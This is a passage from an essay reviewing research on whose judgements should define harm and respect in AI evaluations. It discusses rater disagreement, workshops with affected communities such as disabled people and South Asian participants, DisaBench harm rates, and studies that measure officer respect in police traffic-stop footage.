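Many safety tests contain requests that aren't about any social group, so nobody is obviously an insider. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement about such requests. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from completely benign to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

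A hundred people in the US rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. Asking about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top. The raters also answered questions about their background, moral views, empathy and familiarity with AI.

| What the statistical model used | Share of variation in ratings explained |
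| --- | --- |
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |

People who had more experience of toxicity online, or used social media more often, gave higher ratings. Men, more educated people and more liberal people gave lower ones. Race and sexual orientation didn't predict ratings on their own, but both slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

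The choice of judges may matter more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much raters' traits can explain, because most of the variation comes from the requests, which range from innocent to appalling. With only 100 raters, they also used coarse categories, coding race as white or not white and sexual orientation as straight or not.

Individuals had consistent views that demographic categories missed. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict 50 of a person's ratings. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average when it was given that person's other 100 ratings, and by about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. A tester who wants a panel with varied ideas of harm might therefore do better to ask candidates to rate some examples than to recruit by demographic group.

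### Prompting annotators to use their own experience

Annotators who belong to a group don't necessarily think about their experience as members while they work. They choose a number for each post and move on, often for pay that rewards speed. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), a preliminary study, tested whether prompting people to recall relevant experience first would change their labels.

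The researchers recruited 104 people in the US and Canada. Half had a background relevant to the posts they would see, such as having migrated. Each person labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The researchers wrote the posts to be deniable, without slurs or threats. One reads: "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

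The 44 people in the control arm labelled the posts and explained their choices. The 60 in the other arm first read about a local dispute, such as a heated meeting over housing for migrants, and then discussed it with a chatbot, which asked up to five questions about their own lives. A language model turned their answers into a short first-person account that they could reread while labelling.

| | Prompted | Control |
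| --- | --- | --- |
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Posts labelled "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Posts labelled "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Spread of labels per post (entropy, in bits) | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Entropy is zero when everybody chooses the same label and 2.32 when all five labels are equally common. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was very low in both arms, as one would expect with posts chosen to divide people. It was lower in the arm where people had been thinking about their own lives.

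Recruiting people for their background made no significant difference to harm ratings, although those people said the posts felt more relevant to them. Prompting raised harm ratings by 0.28 points among people with the relevant background and by 0.40 among those without it. In written explanations from 24 participants, people without the relevant background often drew on something the recruiters hadn't asked about, such as social class or where they grew up, which may explain these results.

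Prompted participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that this should have made people agree more, and they agreed less. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since some people take a hint more readily than others. A hint that raised ratings generally could also have spread the labels out, because the control group's labels leaned towards the harmless end. The best evidence against a simple hint comes from the posts that were only about gender, though there were just six of them. Their average rating barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, while the spread of labels grew, so people must have moved in both directions.

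The language model that wrote the personal accounts also introduced errors. The researchers checked 12 of the accounts and found that five contained at least one claim the participant's answers didn't support, so some annotators were consulting slightly inaccurate accounts of their own lives.

### Whether members judge correctly

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that in-group ratings should be the gold standard for detecting toxicity, but they already assume this in their choice of terms. For example, they call it "amplified harm" when outsiders see more harm in a post than group members do. If the outsiders were right, the extra harm would be real and the members would have missed it.

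They support the conclusion by training the same language model on different labels and testing it on 669 new posts. It matched members' verdicts on 75.2% of posts after training on members' labels, and on 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels. The higher score is to be expected, since training on members' labels teaches the model to imitate members. Training on both sets of labels combined gave 74.9%, about two posts fewer than training on members' labels alone.

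Group members' authority also depends on what they are asked. The annotators rated how "toxic, offensive or harmful" a post was to the group it described, which combines at least two questions. Members have the best evidence about whether a post offends them, though each annotator had to answer for a whole community. Harm is harder for them to judge, because much of the damage a stereotype does depends on how outsiders react to it. A Muslim job applicant may know how a post about Muslims makes him feel, but not whether it will make an employer less likely to interview him.

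Whether a post wrongs people depends on reasons. Members of a group have probably thought about those reasons more than most people, and can explain them to an outsider. But an outsider who understands the explanation can then apply it too, much as Williams's insightful observer could.

Belonging to a group may not give someone the relevant experience either. Some of the posts about Muslims concern women who wear a headscarf, but two thirds of the Muslim annotators were men. Men also made up 90% of the Jewish annotators. "Asian" covers people whose families come from dozens of countries and who face different stereotypes. Both Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that people with personal experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, so asking annotators about their experiences may be more useful than asking which groups they belong to.

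Annotators also disagree with one another. In ModelCitizens, alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. Suvarna and colleagues call this moderate and comparable to earlier work. They report alpha by the group a post is about, which doesn't show how well members of that group agreed among themselves. If members often disagree, treating their combined verdict as correct means treating some members as wrong, whether the testers take a majority vote or an average.

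At least three explanations fit members' lower ratings of most posts. Members may recognise harmless remarks that outsiders misread. They may have heard so much worse that they no longer react, which would be another case of adaptive preferences. Or outsiders may be exaggerating for fear of seeming prejudiced. Members are clearly the better judges only if the first or third explanation is right.

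Researchers could learn more by checking the ratings against later events. Based on Perspective API's definition, they could test whether members' or outsiders' ratings better predict which comments make members leave a discussion. But a comment can do harm without driving anyone away, so this test wouldn't cover all harm.

Another test is to let each side read the other's reasons and then rate the posts again. If outsiders usually adopted the members' view and members seldom changed theirs, the result would resemble the arthritis case, where professionals accepted that fatigue belonged on the list once patients had raised it. Munir and colleagues had participants read other people's labels and explanations after labelling, but asked them to reflect on the differences rather than rate the posts again.

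Either test would work better with separate questions about offence and harm. On a single scale, two annotators can both rate a post 3, one because they find it insulting but harmless and the other because they find it polite but dangerous. The dataset will then show them as agreeing.

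## Harm: testing and writing definitions with affected people

The annotators who rated toxic posts and risky requests used a numerical scale that researchers had set, and had no way to say that it measured the wrong thing. A few recent projects have let people test a definition that experts wrote or help write a new one. These projects are small and differ in how much power they gave participants.

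### An expert definition of erasure

Emily Corvi and colleagues published a definition of "erasure" in 2025 for measuring what AI systems say about social groups. They define it as "speech that invokes within-hierarchy similarity to disempower one or more social groups". A hierarchy is an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. Speech counts as erasure if it treats people within a hierarchy as more alike than they are and also entrenches that hierarchy.

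The definition comes with 12 patterns. Six are "equalizing" and deny that groups differ in their needs or history, for example by claiming that a persecution wasn't that bad. The other six are "homogenizing" and treat different people as the same or enforce sameness by keeping some of them out, for example by claiming that a group doesn't exist or calling for its exclusion.

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, took this definition to six two-hour workshops in New York, with 23 participants in all. Each workshop had six activities:

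1. Participants saw a few examples of erasure, without hearing the word, and wrote down similar experiences of their own.
2. They heard the word and proposed definitions.
3. They made up examples of speech that erases people.
4. They labelled 40 short statements as erasure, as harmful in some other way, or as harmless.
5. They read and annotated a handout that set out the experts' definition and patterns.
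6. They discussed longer scenarios, such as a travel assistant that guesses a user's interests from her name.

Participants therefore gave their own views before they saw the experts', and the two sets of views largely matched. Participants also saw erasure as something that happens to groups and reinforces existing disadvantage. One participant described being told "you're a Chinese guy" after saying he was Taiwanese, which fits the pattern of failing to recognise a group.

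The participants' own examples covered only six of the 12 patterns. After reading the handout, they agreed that the other six, which include demands that everyone be treated identically and threats to exclude people, were also erasure. This agreement is weak evidence for those six patterns. Participants may have recognised things they would not have thought of unprompted, but they may also have gone along with a professional-looking document. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people tended to say the handout looked reasonable, and they advise facilitators to ask explicitly what is missing. The handout also used a simpler definition, because people in trial workshops had found the technical terms confusing.

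### Who can be erased

Participants often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not as erasure. One argued that keeping straight people out of Pride events doesn't erase their role in society, since they remain visible everywhere else. Participants also thought an event limited to women was exclusionary but not erasure. They considered it erasure when the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, because this implies that trans women aren't women.

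Participants already knew what the experts thought of the longer announcement, because the handout used it to illustrate erasure, so the participants' view of the shorter one is more informative. One of the experts' patterns covers signs that admit only a single group. A classifier that matched the wording would flag any women-only event, but one that also checked whether the sign entrenched a harmful hierarchy probably wouldn't. The participants were using the experts' definition to correct that pattern, but the definition doesn't specify which hierarchies count, so whoever builds the classifier still has to decide.

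Participants also disagreed about whether it matters who is speaking. Some wanted to hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a friend, because the chatbot's answers represent a company and carry more authority. If they are right, the same sentence could count as erasure in a chatbot's reply but not in a private conversation.

### Harm that no single reply contains

In one scenario, a story generator is given five romantic prompts, such as "first kiss", and writes about a heterosexual couple each time. None of the stories is offensive. A participant said it would be erasure if the system still wrote only about heterosexual couples after 100 prompts.

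The experts' definition can't capture this pattern because it applies to individual pieces of speech. Adding up the scores of separate replies, as Wallach and colleagues did for demeaning text, would give zero however many stories the system wrote. To detect the pattern, testers have to count couples across the whole set of stories.

The participant was right to ask for many more than five stories. Suppose a generator features a same-sex couple in 5% of its stories. The chance that five stories in a row include none is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, so the result in the scenario would prove very little. For 100 stories, the chance falls to 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. Choosing 5% as the expected rate is a value judgement, since testers could use the share of same-sex couples in the population, or a higher figure to make up for past neglect.

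This gap was in one definition, not in expert knowledge as a whole. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* cites earlier work that measured how often different identities appear across a set of model outputs, so an expert with a different background might have spotted the omission.

Participants also wanted the definition to cover failing to credit a group for what it created, as when a company sold mahjong to white customers as its own creation. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this. They were more hesitant about a suggestion that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by dismissing them without hearing them out, because these labels refer to political positions and not to marginalised groups. The researchers kept the final say throughout. They call their use of participatory methods instrumental, meaning that they aimed to improve the definition,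 not to give participants authority over it.

Any adult with experience of online media or AI could join the workshops, because the researchers didn't want to treat one group's experience as definitive. Of the 23 participants, 17 were aged 25 to 34, 13 were Asian and three were Black. The group leaned liberal, and about half used AI in their work. The workshops are a reasonable test of whether the definition makes sense to a mixed group of mostly young New Yorkers, but they are weak evidence about whether the people most often erased would accept it.

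### Harm categories written with disabled people

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) involved affected people before there was a definition to test. The Microsoft team held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, who described how AI systems had failed them. Disabled contributors and red teamers, who deliberately provoke faults in AI systems, also tested several models. Five working sessions then turned the failures into categories of harm.

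A category stayed on the list only if red teamers could observe it in a model's replies and disabled contributors recognised it as a meaningful harm. Contributors could therefore reject a category even if it was easy to measure, but the list also left out any harm that the red teamers had no way to observe.

The result was 12 categories. Some, such as dangerous advice and dehumanization, would probably appear on any list. For example, one model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Other categories are less obvious:

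- **Pity and glorification** covers replies that treat disabled people as tragic or heroic.
- **Digital strain** covers replies so long or so inconsistently formatted that they exhaust people who find text hard to process.
- **Behaviour reinforcement** covers replies that feed a harmful pattern of thought. It has separate categories for mental health and for neurodiversity and learning.

A person who feels unsafe leaving home might ask a chatbot to list everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough list does what the user asked, so a test of helpfulness might reward it, but it also makes the user more afraid.

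These categories are good evidence that general safety tests leave things out, but weaker evidence about who noticed the omissions. Kim and colleagues report that workshop participants identified the same patterns as the red teaming and added others, but they don't specify which ones were added or name any category that contributors vetoed. We therefore can't tell how different the red teamers' own list would have been. The team also recruited workshop participants through a disability employee network, which probably left out many people whose disability keeps them out of work.

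### A harm rate between 12.8% and 40%

The team wrote 175 prompts, 81 ordinary questions and 94 designed to provoke harm, and put them to three models, which produced 525 replies. Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled the replies harmful or safe, with two annotators assigned to each reply. The two annotators agreed on 382 replies and labelled about 67 of these harmful.

The two annotators disagreed about the other 143 replies. A fifth person settled these cases and ruled 57 of them harmful. The overall harm rate depends heavily on what testers do with the disputed replies:

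| Treatment of the 143 disputed replies | Harmful replies | Replies counted | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them all as safe | 67 | 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 | 382 | 17.5% |
| Follow the fifth person's rulings | 124 | 525 | 23.6% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 | 525 | 40.0% |

Each treatment is defensible. A developer looking for faults might count every reply that either annotator found harmful, which gives 40%. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company might count only the replies that both found harmful, which gives 12.8%. The published rankings varied less than the rates. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate, Grok-3 the second highest and Phi-4 the lowest, whether the team left out the disputed replies or followed the fifth person's judgment.

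That fifth person had experience of red teaming but not of disability. The project was designed around lived experience, yet this person supplied 57 of the 124 final verdicts of harm (46%). Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. By the project's own standard, the figure of 23.6% may therefore be too low.

Annotators agreed only weakly about individual replies, even though disabled people had helped write the categories. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement read the same way as alpha, was 0.31. They agreed most on physical harm and stereotyping, and barely better than chance on pity, at 0.09. The team thinks agreement on pity was low because disabled people have different views of it. There were only four annotators, so some of the disagreement could also be personal to them.

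Kim and colleagues conclude that people with lived experience catch harms that standard evaluation misses. The two automated classifiers they tested flagged only 1% and 2% of the replies that annotators had called harmful. But these tools are built to detect hate speech and similar abuse, so they were unlikely to catch pity or bad cooking advice. The team did not ask a matched panel of people without disabilities to label the replies using the same 12 categories. Comparing the two groups' labels would have shown whether lived experience matters for labelling harms as well as for writing the definition.

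### Images of South Asia

For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, researchers at Google asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. Participants wrote prompts, commented on the resulting images alone, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined. From the discussions they drew five dimensions that people used:

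| Dimension | What participants looked for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrectness | A real object looks wrong | A misshapen Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure |
| Missingness | Familiar things are absent | No beaches or railway stations in images of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Details belong to another group or region | A sari from the wrong part of India |
| Coherence | Things appear together that don't belong together | People boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
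| Connotation | The image gives an unwelcome impression | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

An outsider could check the shape of the tower against a photograph, but recognizing most of the other faults requires knowing how people live. Participants sometimes couldn't put this knowledge into words and said only that an image had a certain "vibe". Earlier tests mostly checked for incorrectness, so they were incomplete by these participants' standards.

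Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Some Pakistanis wanted more women in Western clothes, to show a modern country, while others thought this would misrepresent most women. One said that ambassadors would prefer a whitewashed Pakistan but that "we want to have stray cats" and electricity poles. How to combine such conflicting views is a separate problem.

The study shows what people notice, but it produced no scores and had no comparison group. Participants believed that outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, which is plausible but untested. They also discovered limits to their own knowledge. Some Pakistanis celebrated the holiday Nauroz with egg-breaking contests, while another had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi.

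The researchers accept that this way of judging images is slow and hard to generalise, and they want it to complement quicker tests. It would be impractical to run a four-hour workshop for every image a model produces, or even for every new model.

### Scoring images with a community's rubric

Evaluators can save time by consulting people about the definition and automating the scoring. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, researchers held workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK and 17 people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They turned the points participants agreed on into yes-or-no rubrics for six objects, including a guide cane and a traditional drum. GPT-4o then applied each rubric to 50 new images.

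GPT-4o's verdict matched a human researcher's on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. A judge that rejected every image would be useless for finding good ones, but for five of the six objects it would have matched the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did, because most of the images were bad. For a board game called Pallanguzhi, the researcher accepted only 18% of the images, so rejecting them all would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

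Models newer than GPT-4o would probably do better at spotting details such as the arrangement of dots in braille, but they would not remove the need to consult thousands of communities about a much larger number of objects.

### Definitions that AI drafts from existing literature

Having a language model write the definition is even cheaper. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a single prompt and with a system of several AI agents, both using OpenAI's 2025 model o3. Each method produces a set of sentence patterns with gaps, such as "text that mentions a target group and conveys hatred towards it", and lists what can fill each gap.

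The elaborate system simulates experts, including a human rights lawyer and a community advocate, who propose signs of the concept over several rounds, and a moderator who merges their ideas.

The two human graders, who spent about 15 hours each, rated both AI drafts higher than the published definitions on how easily testers could apply them and how finely they distinguished cases. This was true for both hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, though the published definitions were not written for this format. The drafts' main fault was inconsistency. For example, one defined a target group by a list of characteristics, then left some of those characteristics out of the options.

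The researchers also tested how much two definitions of the same concept have in common. They had a language model label a set of texts under both, then measured how well the labels from one definition predicted the labels from the other:

recoverability = 1 − *CE*/*H*

*H* is the uncertainty about the second definition's labels before seeing the first definition's, and *CE* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means the first set of labels fully predicts the second, and 0 means it doesn't help predict the second. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. Different definitions of the same concept can therefore lead to quite different labels, but these scores don't show which definition is better.

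Neither test involved consulting affected people. The grading sheet has a criterion called salience, meaning relevance to the people concerned, and lists "demonstration of stakeholder involvement" as the evidence for it. The elaborate system consulted only simulated people, yet it scored 4 out of 5 for salience on both concepts, while the published definition of hate-based rhetoric scored 2. A developer could easily use such a score to suggest that it had consulted affected people when it had not.

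AI drafting also depends on what people have already written down. In the study of cultural objects, GPT-4o wrote rubrics to compare with the participants' own. Its rubric for a Kasavu sari, a white and gold garment from Kerala, overlapped substantially with theirs. But its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a screen "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. A newer model might avoid this mistake. AI drafts should also improve as more consultations are published. A system that searches the literature can now find digital strain in the DisaBench paper, but only because somebody asked disabled people first.

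Other gaps concern who should decide, rather than what is known. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, so an image of either is accurate. Blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards, which emphasise reading by touch and fit their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. A language model might predict this preference correctly, and a good draft from it could make a measure more valid. The measure would be no more legitimate, though, because the model has no standing to decide for blind people how an image should represent them.

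AI drafts could still save participants a lot of work by giving them something to criticise, but the erasure workshops suggest that people tend to approve of what they are shown. Evaluators would do better to collect people's own examples and definitions before showing them a draft, as Nguyen and colleagues also recommend.

### Whether the expert definitions were wrong

Only the erasure workshops presented people with a finished expert definition. The definition was mostly right about the central cases but incomplete for less typical ones, and at least one of its patterns was too broad when read literally. Nguyen and colleagues report no pattern that participants rejected outright. Similarly, patients with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed nearly all of the professionals' categories and added many more. The evidence on erasure is weaker because participants sometimes agreed only after prompting.

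DisaBench and the South Asian workshops show that general-purpose tests were incomplete, but specialists did not write those tests. A scholar of disability might well have listed pity from the start, and Kim and colleagues drew on disability studies as well as their workshops. An anthropologist who had spent years in Punjab might have noticed the boats at the gurdwara. The apparent gap between experts and affected people may partly be a gap between generalists and anyone who knows the subject well.

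It is also unclear how much the omissions affect scores. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a measuring instrument, so nobody has scored the same replies under both the original and the revised definition of erasure. In DisaBench, 45 of the 175 prompts cover pity and glorification, digital strain, and behaviour reinforcement. Recalculating the models' scores without those prompts would show whether these less obvious categories change the ranking. Other researchers would have to label the replies again to do this, because Kim and colleagues plan to release the prompts and replies but not the annotations, to protect the annotators' privacy.

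## Respect: measuring it when the parties disagree

The DisaBench annotators hardly agreed about pity, which is mainly a failure of respect. People owe respect to a particular person, so it seems odd to measure it without asking that person. But people can be wrong about whether others have treated them with respect.

### Recognising people and thinking highly of them

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, such as their having rights, when deciding how to act. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone's character or conduct, so people can earn more or less of it. A driver who has just sped through a red light may deserve little appraisal respect, but the officer who stops them still owes them recognition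 respect, which plausibly includes telling them the reason for the stop and letting them answer.

Politeness is different from both. In the encyclopedia's example, a teenager who despises adults behaves respectfully towards a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. Police officers can say "sir" throughout a search they have no good reason to make. An officer can also take a driver's explanation seriously while being gruff.

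Philosophers mostly treat respect as an attitude, which a chatbot may not have. But laws and institutions can also express respect or disrespect. Testers can therefore ask whether a chatbot's replies treat users as people with rights and judgement of their own, without deciding what, if anything, the model feels.

Recipients can overlook disrespect or see it where there is none. Recognition self-respect, as *What's a Woman Worth?* describes it, includes believing that one has a legitimate claim to respectful treatment. People who lack it may not notice when others demean them. This resembles the problem of adaptive preferences. Other people expect too much. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, distinguishes hierarchical from egalitarian respect. A city councillor who feels slighted when an officer treats her like any other driver has correctly noticed that he showed her no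 deference, but he didn't owe her any.

The person trying to show respect can be wrong too, because they may misunderstand how to treat someone properly. An officer who means well can still be disrespectful. If neither party has the final word, outsiders may seem the natural judges.

### Outsiders' ratings of police language

In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) studied 981 traffic stops of Black and white drivers that police in Oakland, California, recorded in April 2014. Seventy people read short written exchanges, each containing an officer's remark and whatever the driver had said just before. Without knowing the driver's race, they scored 414 of the officers' remarks on four-point scales for respect, politeness, friendliness, formality and impartiality.

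Two components explained most of the variation in the ratings. One, which the researchers called Respect, combined the scores for respectful, polite, friendly and impartial. The other was mostly formality. The study therefore separated respect from formality but not from politeness.

Voigt and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict the Respect ratings from features of the officer's words. Thanks, apologies and concern for the driver's safety raised the score, while informal titles such as "my man" and stumbling over words lowered it. These features explained about a quarter of the variation, and the model's predictions matched the average rater's scores about as closely as raters' scores matched each other.

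The researchers applied the model to all 36,738 usable remarks. Officers' language to white drivers scored higher for respect than their language to Black drivers, even after allowing for the officer's race, whether there was a search and how the stop ended. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

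This is strong evidence that, judged by a single standard, officers spoke differently to Black and white drivers, but that standard came from raters who were not at the stops. The main article gives the raters' sex and average age (25), but not their race or whether the police had ever stopped them. Saying "my man" lowers an officer's score by the same amount whether the driver hears warmth or contempt. Black drivers were not asked whether they welcomed the features that lowered the score. If they tended to, the racial gap would be misleading.

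### Asking the people the police dealt with

Worden and McLean (2017), in *Citizens’ Subjective Experience and Police Action*, interviewed people in Schenectady, New York, about their encounters with the police and compared their judgements with those of trained observers, who coded recordings of 411 of these encounters. The study was about procedural justice, which is broader than respect and also covers whether officers explain their decisions and have trustworthy motives.

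The procedural justice that observers saw correlated only weakly (0.14) with the procedural justice that people felt they had received. For observed injustice the correlation was −0.31, so people's ratings followed bad treatment more closely than good. In most mismatches, people rated their treatment more highly than observers did. In half the encounters where observers saw little procedural justice, the person involved gave a very high rating, though fewer than a quarter of people under arrest did so in such cases.

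Worden and McLean describe a mismatch in each direction between observers' scores and citizens' ratings. In one case, officers arrested a woman who had repeatedly hit her former partner while holding her child. They explained the law patiently, sympathised with her and let her change her clothes first. The observers' score was high, but hers was very low. In the other case, an officer shouted "Yo bro, get over here" at a man who had been drinking in the street, handcuffed him, found two daggers on him and put him on his knees. The man rated the police highly, but the observers did not.

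The researchers tentatively attribute the generous ratings to people's existing attitudes towards the police. The woman may have been judging the arrest more than the way officers carried it out. Only 14 people gave low ratings to officers whom the observers had rated well, and their most common complaint was about the outcome. Recipients' ratings may therefore partly measure something other than how officers behaved. But the observers aren't necessarily right, since they used scales that researchers had built, and the man may not have minded being called "bro". Using recipients' ratings instead of outsiders' would change the scores a great deal but wouldn't clearly make them more accurate.

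### Defining a good stop in Los Angeles

Researchers on the Everyday Respect project, led from the University of Southern California, asked people what they wanted from a traffic stop before building a measure. In *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles*, Graham, Brown and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who look for a single correct answer have historically favoured the views of the powerful. Police departments can effectively veto research because they buy the tools and control the footage, while drivers have little influence over either.

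The Everyday Respect team surveyed more than 2,000 residents, held interviews and focus groups with residents and officers, studied police training manuals and rode along on patrols. People mentioned respect more often than any other feature of a good stop, according to the team's 2025 presentation to the city's police commission, *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI*.

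Both sides influenced what the project measured. Community members were particularly concerned about questions implying that a driver doesn't belong in the neighbourhood, so annotators recorded such questions. Officers often emphasised how much verbal abuse they get, and annotators recorded insults from drivers as well as from officers.

42 annotators spent 13,000 hours on footage of about 1,000 stops, half of which involved a search. They included former officers, people with a past arrest and other residents. They rated how respectfully the officer acted towards the driver, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and how respectfully the driver acted towards the officer. They also explained their ratings in writing.

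Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, combined the fieldwork with training materials and earlier research to produce a rubric. The version for officers has three kinds of respect:

| Kind of respect | Respectful | Disrespectful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional | Warmth, empathy, thanks or an apology | Insults, needless escalation, wasting the driver's time |
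| Professional | A greeting, an introduction, staying calm | Opening with an order, sarcasm or mockery |
| Communicative | Explaining the stop, asking for the driver's side, saying when the driver is free to leave | Interrupting, giving no explanation |

A separate category covers circumstances that may affect the judgement, such as threats or a driver who hides their hands. Much of the emotional and professional content is politeness. The communicative part is closer to recognition respect, because an officer who explains the stop and listens to the answer treats the driver as someone who deserves reasons. Questions about whether a driver belongs in the area have no separate entry, even though they were a central concern for residents.

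A language model uses the rubric to classify the reasons that annotators wrote, so that researchers can check whether an AI-written explanation relies on the same ones. The ratings themselves don't come from the rubric.

The project consulted much more widely than Voigt and colleagues did, but it falls short of coproduction because residents and officers only supplied ideas, and researchers wrote the rubric. The footage could not leave police headquarters, so the annotators worked there.

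### Which annotators rated officers more highly

For the 2026 study, 27 annotators produced 1,362 annotations. The table compares two groups' ratings of respect with those of residents who had neither police experience nor a history of arrest. It shows how many points higher each group's ratings were, after adjusting for the perceived characteristics of the officer and the driver.

| Annotators | Rating of officers | Rating of drivers |
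| --- | --- | --- |
| History of arrest or incarceration (2 people) | +0.553 | +0.174 (not significant) |
| Police experience (5 people) | +0.526 | +0.837 |

The annotators' race, age and gender had no significant effect, though with only 27 people the study could easily have missed modest ones.

Golazizian and colleagues note that the results contradict the intuition that people who have been on opposite sides judge each other harshly. On these figures, a tester who added people with a history of arrest to make a panel stricter would have made it more lenient. Group members in the toxicity study also often saw less harm than outsiders did.

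But two people can't represent everyone in Los Angeles with a history of arrest. Their 190 annotations are reasonable evidence of how they see traffic stops, but very weak evidence of how anyone else does. The 95% confidence interval for their rating of officers is wide, from 0.206 to 0.900, and it doesn't account for how they came to take part. The team recruited partly through job listings, and people who deeply distrust the police would probably not apply to work at police headquarters.

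None of the annotators was the driver in the stop, either. In Schenectady, people under arrest gave less generous ratings than others, but they were rating their own treatment. Someone with a past arrest who watches a stranger's stop may be comparing it with a worse one of their own. Asking drivers is feasible, since a study by Washington State's traffic safety commission (WTSC) collected the views of drivers, officers and third parties.

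Another result casts some doubt on all the annotators' ratings. Officers who seemed to have a foreign accent were rated 1.36 points lower than other officers, more than twice the difference between the groups. Those officers may really have been less respectful, or the result may come from a handful of stops. But if annotators were marking down the accent itself, the scores partly reflected something other than respect, which is one of the two ways Messick says a test can go wrong.

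The project's findings on race also differ from those in Oakland. LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops* reports that in stops without a search, officers treated Black drivers with more respect than Hispanic drivers, and wealthier-looking drivers with more respect than others. The researchers found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers. The difference from Oakland may come from the city, the period or the method, since one study scored single remarks and the other scored whole stops. The comparison for stops without a search could also have missed a real gap, because it included only 66 white drivers.

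### A separate prediction for each group

Golazizian and colleagues trained a language model to predict how a particular annotator would rate a stop. The model receives a transcript and the annotator's group, age, race and gender, and produces a rating with a short explanation. The rating therefore estimates how respectful a person with this background would probably consider the officer.

After basic training, the model's predictions for officers were off by an average of 0.35 points for annotators with a history of arrest, 0.57 for residents with neither background and 0.74 for annotators with police experience. The group with the most accurate predictions had only two members, and their ratings varied less than those of the police group, which makes them easier to predict. The researchers also tested the model on new stops but with the same annotators it had learned from, so the results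 don't show how well it would predict the ratings of a third person with a history of arrest.

The model also uses only words, while the annotators could see and hear the stop. The team plans to add audio and video, though this may introduce other errors. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case out of four, AI models couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer handcuffed someone.

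With separate predictions for each group, at least nobody has to decide which group has the right idea of respect. Graham and colleagues want to measure how well communication fits the needs of different groups, "not simply whether it is good or bad". That may be enough for training officers, who could learn that a joke former officers consider friendly sounds like mockery to other residents.

But somebody still had to choose the groups. Drivers who speak little English get no prediction of their own, and neither do people whom the police have often searched but never arrested. A prediction of what a group would say also only describes opinion, as a poll does, until someone uses it to judge an officer.

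Benjamin Graham, who helps to manage the project, told LAist that departments could use the tool to identify respectful officers for promotion or training positions. Suppose two officers are competing for one post, and the model predicts these average ratings:

| Predicted rating (invented figures) | Officer A | Officer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By people with police experience | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| By residents with neither background | 3.4 | 3.8 |

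Officer A is more respectful by the first group's standard and officer B by the second's. The department has to decide whose rating counts, or how to combine them, and that decision amounts to choosing a definition of respect. With this model, the department makes that choice when it decides on the promotion rather than when the data is labelled.

Postponing the decision about whose ratings should count lets a police commission debate it in public, whereas few people would notice it in a set of annotation guidelines. The risk is that a manager settles it by accepting the software's default setting. When LAist published its report, the Los Angeles police had not said whether they would use the tool.

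### Testing a chatbot for respect

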